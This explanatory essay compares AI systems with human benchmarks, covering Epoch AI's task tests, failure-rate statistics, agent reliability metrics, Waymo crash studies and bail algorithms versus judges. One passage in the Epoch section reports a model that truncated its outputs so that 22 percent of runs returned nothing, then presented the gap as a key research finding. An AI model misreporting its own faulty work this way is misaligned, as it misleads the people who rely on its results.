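A *human benchmark* is the measured performance of people on the same task as the machine, under matched conditions. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that researchers examine the machine's score sceptically but pay little attention to how they chose and scored the people. Buckner calls the habit of judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability "anthropofabulation". It is just as easy to underestimate people, since almost any machine will look good beside volunteers who are tired or don't know the subject.

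*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers who use a human benchmark to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the researchers recruited them. Developers should also describe the test conditions, the resources people could use, and any differences from the test the AI took. If there is no human benchmark, they should explain why and offer another point of reference. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports by three leading developers against the standard. All three gave some of the details it recommends for tests in general, but inconsistently, and a few details were missing from every report.

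The conditions of a test can change the result. A doctor who would normally look up a dose will do worse if the test forbids it. People who earn a fixed fee per answer have a reason to hurry. If the machine gets five attempts and researchers count its best one, people should get five attempts too.

Testing people and machines under identical conditions isn't always fair, however. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows a distinction from the study of language and child development. Competence is what people or machines know, and performance is what they do when tested. Babies drop their toys as though they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They apparently expect unsupported objects to fall, and drop toys because they have poor control of their hands.

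Machines can have similar limits. Some image-recognition programs, which had to choose a label from a fixed list, labelled patterns of black, white and grey as a crossword puzzle. No person would do this spontaneously, but when Zhou and Firestone gave people a similarly restricted choice, their choices matched the programs' labels more often than expected by chance.

In one experiment, researchers gave people and programs identical fragments of photographs. People could recognise an aeroplane from a small fragment, but their accuracy dropped abruptly if it was any smaller, while the programs' accuracy fell gradually. When other researchers repeated the test with fragments selected for the programs, the programs' accuracy dropped just as abruptly, so the first test had not shown a deep difference between people and programs. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) warn in *Five points to check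 when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that researchers' human point of view can distort how they interpret such results.

Some differences between people and machines remain even when the comparison is fair. Firestone reports that nine image-recognition networks of an older design did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Firestone regards this as a real gap in competence.

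For reliability, performance usually matters more than competence. A patient who receives the wrong drug is no better off if the machine would have chosen correctly from a longer list. A machine sold with the short list should therefore be tested with the short list. Likewise, a hospital that wants to know how well its night staff perform should test them at night rather than when they are rested. Competence matters when judging whether a failure would be easy to fix or is likely to recur in other conditions.

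Researchers also have to decide which people to compare the machine with. The average driver's record includes crashes by people who were drunk or half asleep, so a machine could beat the average and still be more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver. The relevant comparison is with the drivers the machine would replace, such as professional bus drivers. If it would mostly replace drunk drivers, it may improve safety even without matching the average.

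Epoch AI, a research group, judges AI models by the standard it expects of its own employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how its staff graded models on ordinary tasks at the organisation, such as designing a chart or planning a research project. Each task has a list of requirements an employee's work would have to meet, and a score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. The October test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models averaged 65 percent, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. While running a pilot experiment, one of these two models limited the length of answers so tightly that 22 percent of runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing.

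*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met the standard of an Epoch employee, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. A model that falls short of that standard might still match an inexperienced freelancer, so anyone who says that AI has matched people at a task should specify which people.

The best models may have reached the October average of 65 percent by meeting the easier requirements and missing the harder ones, so the score doesn't mean that they can do 65 percent of Epoch's work. Epoch also removed a basic charting task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Removing it makes sense in a test of what remains to be automated, but it leaves a larger share of tasks that models fail. The standard expected of employees also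 isn't a measured human success rate, because employees sometimes fall short of it. Measuring their reliability would mean grading their first drafts against the same requirements, ideally without telling the graders who wrote what.

### What a clean record proves

Some failures are so rare that a test may not produce any. An AI agent that harmfully deletes a file once in every 1,000 tasks on average would still complete 1,000 tasks without doing so about 37 percent of the time, so a test of that length with no such deletions doesn't show that an agent will never make one.

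To find out how high the true rate could be, let *p* be the chance of a harmful deletion on each task, and assume that the tasks are independent of one another. The chance of *n* tasks without a deletion is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out values of *p* for which a clean record would have less than a 5 percent chance. The highest value that remains satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so

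*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the *rule of three*, if a system completes 1,000 test tasks without a harmful deletion, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate of harmful deletions is 3 per 1,000 tasks, or 3,000 per million. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

The rule also applies to people. A clerk who has handled 1,000 files without losing one has the same upper bound on the error rate as the agent, but this doesn't prove that the two are equally safe. If clerks are known to lose one file in 10,000, an agent would need to handle about 30,000 files without losing one to show with the same confidence that it does better.

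Repeating a task adds less information than trying a new one. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of their 26 τ-bench tasks five times, for a total of 130 runs. If those runs were independent and had no serious failures, the upper bound on the serious failure rate would be about 2.3 percent. But if an agent always did the same thing on the same task, the four repeats of each task would add nothing, and the upper bound from 26 tasks without a serious failure would be about 11 percent. Neither figure applies to kinds of tasks that weren't in the test.

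Testing alone is not a practical way to show that the most dangerous failures are rare enough. According to Rabanser and colleagues, American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night. Engineers therefore also work out how parts can fail and how likely each failure is. This is harder for a language model, which consists of billions of learned numbers and doesn't divide neatly into parts with known failure rates.

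### Measures other than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues based their study of AI agents on safety engineering, where an average success rate isn't enough to certify a system. They divided reliability into four dimensions and devised twelve metrics to measure them. Researchers have measured some of the same qualities in people, but with different tests.

| Dimension | What the metrics cover | Nearest human evidence |
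|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and cost about the same | Noise audits |
| Robustness (3 metrics) | Whether the agent still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the instructions | Experiments on how wording affects choices |
| Predictability (3 metrics) | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate and is higher when it succeeds | Studies of forecasters |
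| Safety (2 metrics) | How often the agent breaks a constraint, and how much harm results | Observations of cockpit crews, accident records |

The formula for consistency of outcome is simple. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, the variance of its results is *p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when *p* is 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives

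1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*) = (2*p* − 1)²

An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64. One that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always fails scores 1, because it is perfectly consistent. Researchers therefore need to read the metric alongside accuracy. They usually estimate *p* from a few runs, which raises the score. With five runs per task, an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score about 0.2 on average instead of 0.

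A 90 percent success rate is less impressive when an agent has to succeed repeatedly. If the attempts are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent. An office that gave the agent eight such tasks a day would have at least one failure on most days.

A recent result shows why accuracy and consistency need separate measurements. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra correctly answered 62.5 percent of the questions in a test of financial and data analysis on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If the questions were equally hard, Astra would have been right about 91 percent of the time on each attempt, and its results would have varied between attempts. But the result would be the same if Astra always got the same 62.5 percent of the questions right and the rest wrong. In that case, its user could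 learn which questions not to give it.

Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. Their overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench but barely rose on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

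The agents coped well when a tool timed out or returned an error, but many were still sensitive to rewording, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Newer models' confidence matched their average success rate better than older models' did. But on GAIA, their confidence was no better at separating the tasks they got right from those they got wrong, and for some of the newest models it was worse. An agent that is right 80 percent of the time and reports 80 percent confidence in every answer is well calibrated, but the user can't tell from its confidence which answers to check.

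The study covers only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, so other tasks or set-ups could give different results. It shows that agents are inconsistent, but it included no human participants, so it doesn't show that agents are less consistent than a clerk doing the same work.

Testing the clerk in the same way would be difficult because a person who does the same task five times remembers the earlier attempts. A noise audit avoids this problem, but it measures disagreement among staff, whereas five runs of one program measure how much that program's own results vary. Slipping disguised copies of old files into the clerk's work weeks later would give a closer comparison. A person's steps are also hard to record, since many are mental.

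The human evidence is better for some of the other metrics. People are sensitive to wording too. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people's choice between two health programmes changed when the description counted deaths instead of lives saved, although the outcomes were the same. The meteorologist Glenn Brier devised the Brier score in 1950 to grade weather forecasts, and Rabanser and colleagues use it as their overall measure of predictability. Researchers could use it to compare people and agents directly if both gave their confidence on the same tasks.

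### Counting failures and weighing them

Rabanser and colleagues measure separately how often an agent breaks constraints and how severe the violations are. They give low-severity violations a weight of 0.25, medium ones 0.5 and high ones 1. To get the combined safety score, they multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average weight of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. Here are two imaginary agents that each complete 1,000 tasks.

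| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a violation | 100 | 25 |
| Severity of each violation | Low (0.25) | High (1) |
| Share of tasks without a violation | 90 percent | 97.5 percent |
| Combined safety score | 0.975 | 0.975 |

The combined score treats a serious violation as only four times as bad as a minor one, but the difference can be much larger. Suppose that each of A's violations is a badly formatted receipt that costs £4 to correct, and each of B's exposes a customer's bank details and costs £10,000, which is 2,500 times as much. A's violations then cost £400 in total and B's cost £250,000. Yet the combined score makes the two agents look equally safe, and B looks better if we only count violations.

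In the τ-bench results, the newest models broke constraints much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. However, a language model did the grading, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unreliable too. They also leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because good results on the other dimensions could hide a rare catastrophe.

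Another approach is to fail any work that contains a serious error. IBTimes UK describes a benchmark of legal assignments in which one serious factual mistake, such as citing a case that doesn't exist, reduces the main score to zero. This prevents good formatting from making up for a false citation, but it gives a memo with one invented case the same score as a memo whose advice would lose the client's lawsuit.

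Comparisons with people also need to account for how serious the errors are. If most of the pharmacists' 82 errors were misspelt names and most of the machine's 38 were tenfold overdoses, the machine would be more dangerous, even before adjusting for its easier prescriptions. The hospital would need a separate limit on overdoses that applied however few names the machine misspelt.

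## Driverless cars compared with human drivers

The largest field comparison between a machine and people doing the same job comes from Waymo, a taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, according to Waymo's public data hub. A passenger chooses the destination, and software decides when to brake or turn without anyone approving each move. Researchers can compare the software's crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same places.

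### How the studies work

Comparing Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers requires only crash counts and mileage for each. Waymo's crash counts come from reports that NHTSA, the US road safety agency, has required from operators of automated vehicles since 2021. The company publishes its mileage voluntarily. For human drivers, Waymo's researchers use police crash records and official estimates of total miles driven.

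The raw crash numbers for Waymo and human drivers aren't comparable, because Waymo has had to report minor scrapes that ordinary drivers wouldn't report to the police. The researchers therefore concentrate on crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police, so the researchers divide the human injury crash rate by 0.68. They don't adjust the human rates for airbag crashes or serious-injury crashes.

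To match Waymo's driving, the comparisons also leave out freeways, count only passenger vehicles, and weight each part of a city by its share of Waymo's mileage. This is the same adjustment as applying the pharmacists' error rates to the machine's prescriptions.

It is easy to compare human drivers and driverless cars in mismatched units, so the researchers count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A Waymo that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as either of them, yet it would look twice as dangerous if compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles.

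The RAVE checklist (for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) collects rules for such studies. One is to report crashes per mile, because miles per crash can mislead. If a machine goes 250,000 miles farther between crashes than people do, it has 25 percent fewer crashes per mile when people crash every 750,000 miles, but 50 percent fewer when they crash every 250,000. The checklist's first author, Scanlon, is also an author of Waymo's studies, so their following it is a sign of careful work but not an outside check.

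### Injuries

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) is the main peer-reviewed study and covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark (95 percent confidence interval 87 to 99 percent). They had 91 percent fewer intersection crashes that set off an airbag (76 to 98 percent). They also had 92 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82 percent fewer with cyclists, both statistically significant reductions. Waymo's cars did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 crash types.

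The data hub has since extended the comparison to almost five times the distance.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent fewer |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent fewer |

At these rates, Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles, and human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. For serious injuries and deaths, the numbers are about 3 and 58. A count as small as 3 could be partly luck, and the fleet's true average could be nearly 9, but even 9 would be 85 percent fewer than 58.

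Correcting for unreported crashes changes the comparison only modestly. Without the correction, the human injury rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82 percent to 74 percent.

The largest part of the advantage comes from intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 404. The advantage is smallest in percentage terms for rear-end crashes, where Waymo had 88 and human drivers would have had 169. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's total, and the other driver is usually the one who fails to stop. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines the company's accounts of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved an injury or an airbag deployment. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind.

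### Deaths

In 2016 RAND's *Driving to Safety* argued that developers could not prove driverless cars safe just by driving them. Deaths and injuries are so rare per mile that the cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. That would have taken the fleets of the time decades or centuries, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers*. The lower figure follows from the rule of three. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.000000012 = 250 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers.

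Waymo has now driven further than that, but not without a death. News reports describe three fatal crashes involving its driverless cars:

- In January 2025 a speeding SUV ran into cars waiting at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo. One person died, as Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* recounts.
- In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit the motorcycle, according to Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*.
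- In August 2026 an SUV in Dallas struck a man crossing the road and threw him about 30 feet into the side of an empty Waymo, which had already slowed to about 5 mph. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports that the police blamed nobody.

None of these deaths seems to have been Waymo's fault, but the rest of the comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. Counted that way, Waymo had two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, excluding the Dallas crash, which happened after June. The rule of three therefore can't be used here, because it works only for a count of zero.

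A comparable human rate can be calculated from a study by Teoh and colleagues at IIHS, the insurers' research institute. In the areas they studied, 4,895 human drivers were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than 1.2 partly because it counts every driver in a crash. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six such crashes over Waymo's distance, compared with Waymo's two. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent threshold. The evidence on deaths therefore favours Waymo but is not yet conclusive.

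Counting only deaths that Waymo's cars caused would reduce the number to zero and the upper bound to 1.1 per 100 million miles. But the human rate would then have to exclude deaths that no driver caused, so it isn't clear that 1.1 would be lower than the human rate.

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, its mileage is still too low. It points instead to simulations of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. The results are encouraging, but the simulations only recreate human drivers' crashes, so they leave out any kinds that only software would cause.

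A neurosurgeon quoted by Schneier on Security thinks the benefit is already large enough to act on, and compares driverless cars to a drug that works so well that doctors end the trial early. An author of the book *Driving Intelligence* replies that regulators would have halted a drug trial after so many deaths. This reply overlooks the control group. Researchers expect some patients to die in a trial, and they test whether fewer die with the drug. The neurosurgeon's comparison is also inexact, because nobody has randomly assigned journeys to Waymo and to human drivers. The evidence of a benefit therefore depends on how well the researchers matched the roads.

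### Who does the counting

Waymo's employees write most of these studies, but anyone can check part of their work because the crash reports are public and the hub's data is available to download. Teoh and colleagues did their own count, without using Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. They read the accounts of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles between 2021 and 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Their answer was yes or maybe for only 22 percent.

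Waymo's cars had an estimated 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers, with a confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. Waymo's rate in Austin was 3 percent higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on only two crashes. The estimates use mileage data from Waymo.

Both sets of studies find that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the size of the difference depends on choices that reasonable researchers make differently. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Part of the gap comes from the correction for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues also averaged over the whole urban area, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its taxis drive most, and crashes are more common in dense districts. Waymo's estimated advantage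 in the city falls from 90 percent fewer injury crashes with its own benchmark to about 76 percent fewer with Teoh and colleagues', although the two studies also cover different years and count Waymo's crashes differently.

Insurance claims offer another check. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million driverless miles with those against human drivers. Waymo had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for bodily injury. According to NBC Bay Area, the study used claims to measure how often each was found liable, so a Waymo hit from behind at a red light would not normally count against it. Swiss Re also compared Waymo with only human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, in case its advantage came from having newer vehicles. The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent. The study does not rely on police records, but it is not independent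 of Waymo, which helped to write this one too.

Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars rather than better driving. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 48 percent of the Waymos that crashed had nobody inside to hurt. But a Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by 82 percent, the same as injury crashes, so empty cars are unlikely to explain most of the reduction.

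The human benchmark is an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a careful person. Waymo does make that stronger claim about a crash in January 2026, when one of its cars hit and slightly injured a nine-year-old who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that, according to the company, the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph, while its model showed that a fully attentive driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. But Waymo's model assumes the driver is in the same situation as the car, and a careful person who saw children and a crossing guard at drop-off time might already have been going slower than 17 mph.

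### Chosen roads and remote helpers

Waymo chooses where its cars drive, and matching can correct for this only on roads where human drivers' crashes are recorded and Waymo's cars have driven enough. None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow. The researchers also can't adjust for the time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. This may make Waymo look worse in the comparison, since crashes are more frequent late at night and 41 percent of Waymo's crashes in Teoh and colleagues' study happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes.

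The most important gap in the hub's comparison is freeways. It covers only surface streets, so its 82 percent reduction in injuries does not show that the cars are ready for a closed lane on a freeway. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025. It stopped in May 2026 after its cars had trouble with construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles to correct the software. But in November, three Waymos drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an imminent hazard, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries,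 and suspended freeway service in other states as well.

When the software is unsure, it can also send a question to a remote assistant. Waymo says the assistants supply information while the software keeps driving, and that an outside audit found the arrangement in line with industry practice. Waymo's safety record therefore reflects the work of both the software and the assistants, who can also make mistakes. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and sent an assistant in Michigan a question about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Federal investigators found that six vehicles in all had passed the bus, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

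### Failures that a whole fleet shares

By January 2026, Waymos had illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin about two dozen times since the start of the school year. The company had updated its software in November 2025 and filed a recall in December, but the violations continued. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked on 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the update, though Waymo says it has had no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). The agency has not reached a conclusion.

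Waymo says it is better than people around school buses, and notes that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year. This proves little without data on how often Waymos and human drivers each met stopped buses. Waymo's two dozen violations in five months come to roughly 50 in a school year, or 0.5 percent of 10,000. Its cars did better than people only if they made up more than 0.5 percent of the traffic that met stopped buses, and nobody has published that share. No child was hit in these incidents, so they don't appear in the injury figures.

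Every Waymo runs much the same software, so one flaw can affect the whole fleet, whereas a person who misjudges a school bus is only one driver. In *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, Lung and Carlson (2026) describe how the taxis froze and blocked traffic during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 because the traffic lights were out. Human drivers were no doubt confused too, but they did not all stop for the same reason. Shared software also has the advantage that one good correction reaches every car, although the school bus update reached all of them within weeks and did not solve the problem.

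The software's mistakes tend to be stopping when or where it shouldn't, and the statistics miss some of the harm this causes. In October 2025, a Waymo that was not yet approved for freeways drove onto one by mistake near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right lane. A driver steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The two people in the truck complained of back pain. Because nothing touched the Waymo, the hub's method would leave out a crash like this even on a city street. Police databases also omit vehicles that made no contact, so the same rule applies to human drivers, but it favours whichever kind of driver more often causes crashes without being in them.

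### Other companies' cars

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo. In October 2023 a human driver hit a woman there and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The car braked, but she ended up underneath it, and it then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Regulators found discrepancies in the company's account of the crash, which contributed to General Motors' decision to close the project, according to Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026).

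Teoh and colleagues counted 32 driverless Cruise crashes in San Francisco that were serious enough to report to the police, compared with 25 for Waymo, although Cruise stopped driverless operation more than a year before their data ended. They couldn't calculate a crash rate for Cruise because it did not publish its mileage in a usable form. Tesla, which runs a smaller service, blacks out most of the details in its crash reports. The Los Angeles Times reports in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the car's launch in Austin. Waymo's results therefore don't show a city that another company's cars are safe enough to allow on its roads.

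A lesson from one system's failure can be hard to apply. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo's engineers may have made its cars more reluctant to move after a collision because of the Cruise incident. When another pedestrian was thrown towards a Waymo in Dallas, the car stopped and stayed still. But when a teenager climbed out of a moving Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, the car braked, ran onto his foot and stayed there for more than eight minutes until emergency workers lifted it off.

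### How much authority the cars have

A Waymo carries out its own manoeuvres without supervision. Nobody approves a turn in advance, and nobody can undo a collision. On the city streets where researchers have compared them, these cars have injured people far less often per mile than human drivers have. For taxi rides on those streets, the argument for replacing humans with machines can therefore use a measured error rate for the machine, which it usually lacks.

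Driverless cars have authority only over their own driving. Passengers choose the destinations, the company decides which streets to serve, and California took the cars off freeways simply by issuing an order. Regulators can do this because a car in a construction zone is easy to see and the law requires companies to report crashes. The harm done by an official who secretly favours friends, or a commander who starts a war, is much harder to count or stop. Waymo's safety record provides no evidence of how a machine would use an official's or a commander's powers, because its cars have never had them.

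## Algorithms compared with judges and doctors

Bail judges and doctors make predictions about people, and later events often show whether they were right. A released defendant may fail to return to court, and a missed tumour is usually found later. Researchers can therefore compare the accuracy of algorithms with that of judges and doctors. In most of their trials, though, a person receives the algorithm's output and can reject it. These trials test the algorithm's advice, and the results could be quite different if the algorithm had the authority to decide.

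### A simulated replacement for New York's judges

After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) asked whether an algorithm would have made better decisions. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court, so "crime" in the paper's main results mostly means a missed court date.

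Kleinberg and colleagues trained the algorithm on defendants whom judges had released, to learn which facts in the file were associated with missing court. They dealt with selective labels by using contraction, the method from the earlier bank example. It suits New York because the courts there assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The algorithm started with the people lenient judges had released and removed the riskiest until the share still free matched a stricter judge's release rate. The researchers then compared how many people in this group and in the stricter judge's released group had missed court, which required no guesses about people in jail.

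The best-known figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm decides every case. The algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. For example, if judges jail 30 of 100 defendants and 10 of the 70 they release miss court, the algorithm could jail 30 and have 7 or 8 miss court, or jail about 17 and still have 10 miss court. In the simulation, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and racial disparities shrank. These results depend on the assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar files. The comparison between lenient and strict judges is a check on that assumption.

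The simulated gains are possible even if only some judges predict badly. According to Courthouse News, the economist Ashesh Rambachan later estimated that at least 20 percent of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

### Untrained people and the COMPAS score

In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid published an experiment comparing COMPAS, a commercial risk score that some American courts use, with people who had no training in criminal justice. The participants read a short description of a defendant and predicted whether that person would reoffend. COMPAS was only slightly more accurate than the participants. It was right about 65 percent of the time, compared with about 62 percent for them.

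Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly identical results. But when they used three other sets of defendants, the algorithms predicted better than the people. The original experiment had told participants after each answer whether they were right, which lets people adjust their later guesses. Judges seldom get such quick feedback, and without it the participants did even worse compared with the algorithms. The algorithms also did better than people when both had more facts about each defendant.

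Neither experiment tested judges, so they don't show whether courts should replace judges with an algorithm. They show that how people compare with an algorithm depends on the conditions of the test. Even when COMPAS was slightly more accurate than people, it was wrong about a third of the time.

### When judges overrule the algorithm

When a court uses an algorithm as an adviser, the judge can make exceptions, like the expert in Meehl's example who knows about the broken leg. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, measures how good bail judges' exceptions are. A judge may overrule the algorithm because they assess the risk differently or because they prefer to release more people. That preference leads to more misconduct but doesn't make the judge a worse predictor, so the paper compares each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate.

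Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of them chose their exceptions no better than chance. The other 10 percent were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. This supports Meehl's view that most experts see more valid exceptions ("broken legs") than there are, but a ban on exceptions would also prevent some good decisions. A court could in principle reserve the power to overrule for judges who have shown they use it well, though it would need a long record of each judge's exceptions to identify them.

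Advice can also influence a judge without adding any information. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright thinks recommendations may change the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For example, a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point out that the algorithm recommended release. The Minneapolis Fed, where Albright works, describes a spectrum of arrangements between human discretion and binding algorithmic rules. If judges take a risk by rejecting an algorithm's advice, the algorithm already has some authority over their decisions.

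### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial of a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the trial as the first field experiment of its kind. At a first hearing in the county, a judge either releases the defendant on a signature alone or sets cash bail. The score uses age and nine facts about criminal history to rate the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. The judge saw the ratings and the recommendation only in a random selection of hearings.

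Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data from 1,891 hearings.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2 percent | 25.6 percent |
| Score recommended cash bail | 36.5 percent | 35.3 percent |
| Judge's decision matched the score | 69.9 percent | 75.5 percent |

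The judge agreed with the score a little more often after seeing it, but made errors at the same rate. An error means either that someone released on a signature then misbehaved, or that someone given cash bail would have behaved without it. Nobody can observe the second kind of error directly, but random assignment allows a comparison of total errors with and without the score.

Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, the judge sets cash bail for 250, and 150 of the others misbehave. With the score, the judge sets it for 260, and 145 of the others misbehave. Suppose also that *U* defendants in each group would misbehave if released on a signature. Without the score, the judge correctly sets bail for *U* − 150 of them and needlessly sets it for 250 − (*U* − 150), or 400 − *U*, other defendants. Adding the 150 wrongly released gives 550 − *U* errors. With the score, the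 judge needlessly sets bail for 260 − (*U* − 145), or 405 − *U*, and adding the 145 wrongly released again gives 550 − *U*. The score doesn't change the number of errors, and we can tell this without knowing *U* because random assignment makes it about the same in both groups.

The judge made every decision in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues had to calculate how the score would have done alone. In 357 hearings, the judge released someone on a signature when the score recommended cash bail, and the defendant's later behaviour showed whether the judge or the score was right. In another 159, the judge set cash bail when the score recommended a signature. How those defendants would have behaved without cash bail is unknown, so the researchers could only calculate the best and worst cases for the score. Even with this uncertainty, following the score alone would have led to significantly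 more errors than the judge made in predicting missed court dates and violent crime. Too many people who would have behaved without cash bail would have been given it. A language model also did worse than the judge, but the paper dates from 2024 and current models are far more capable.
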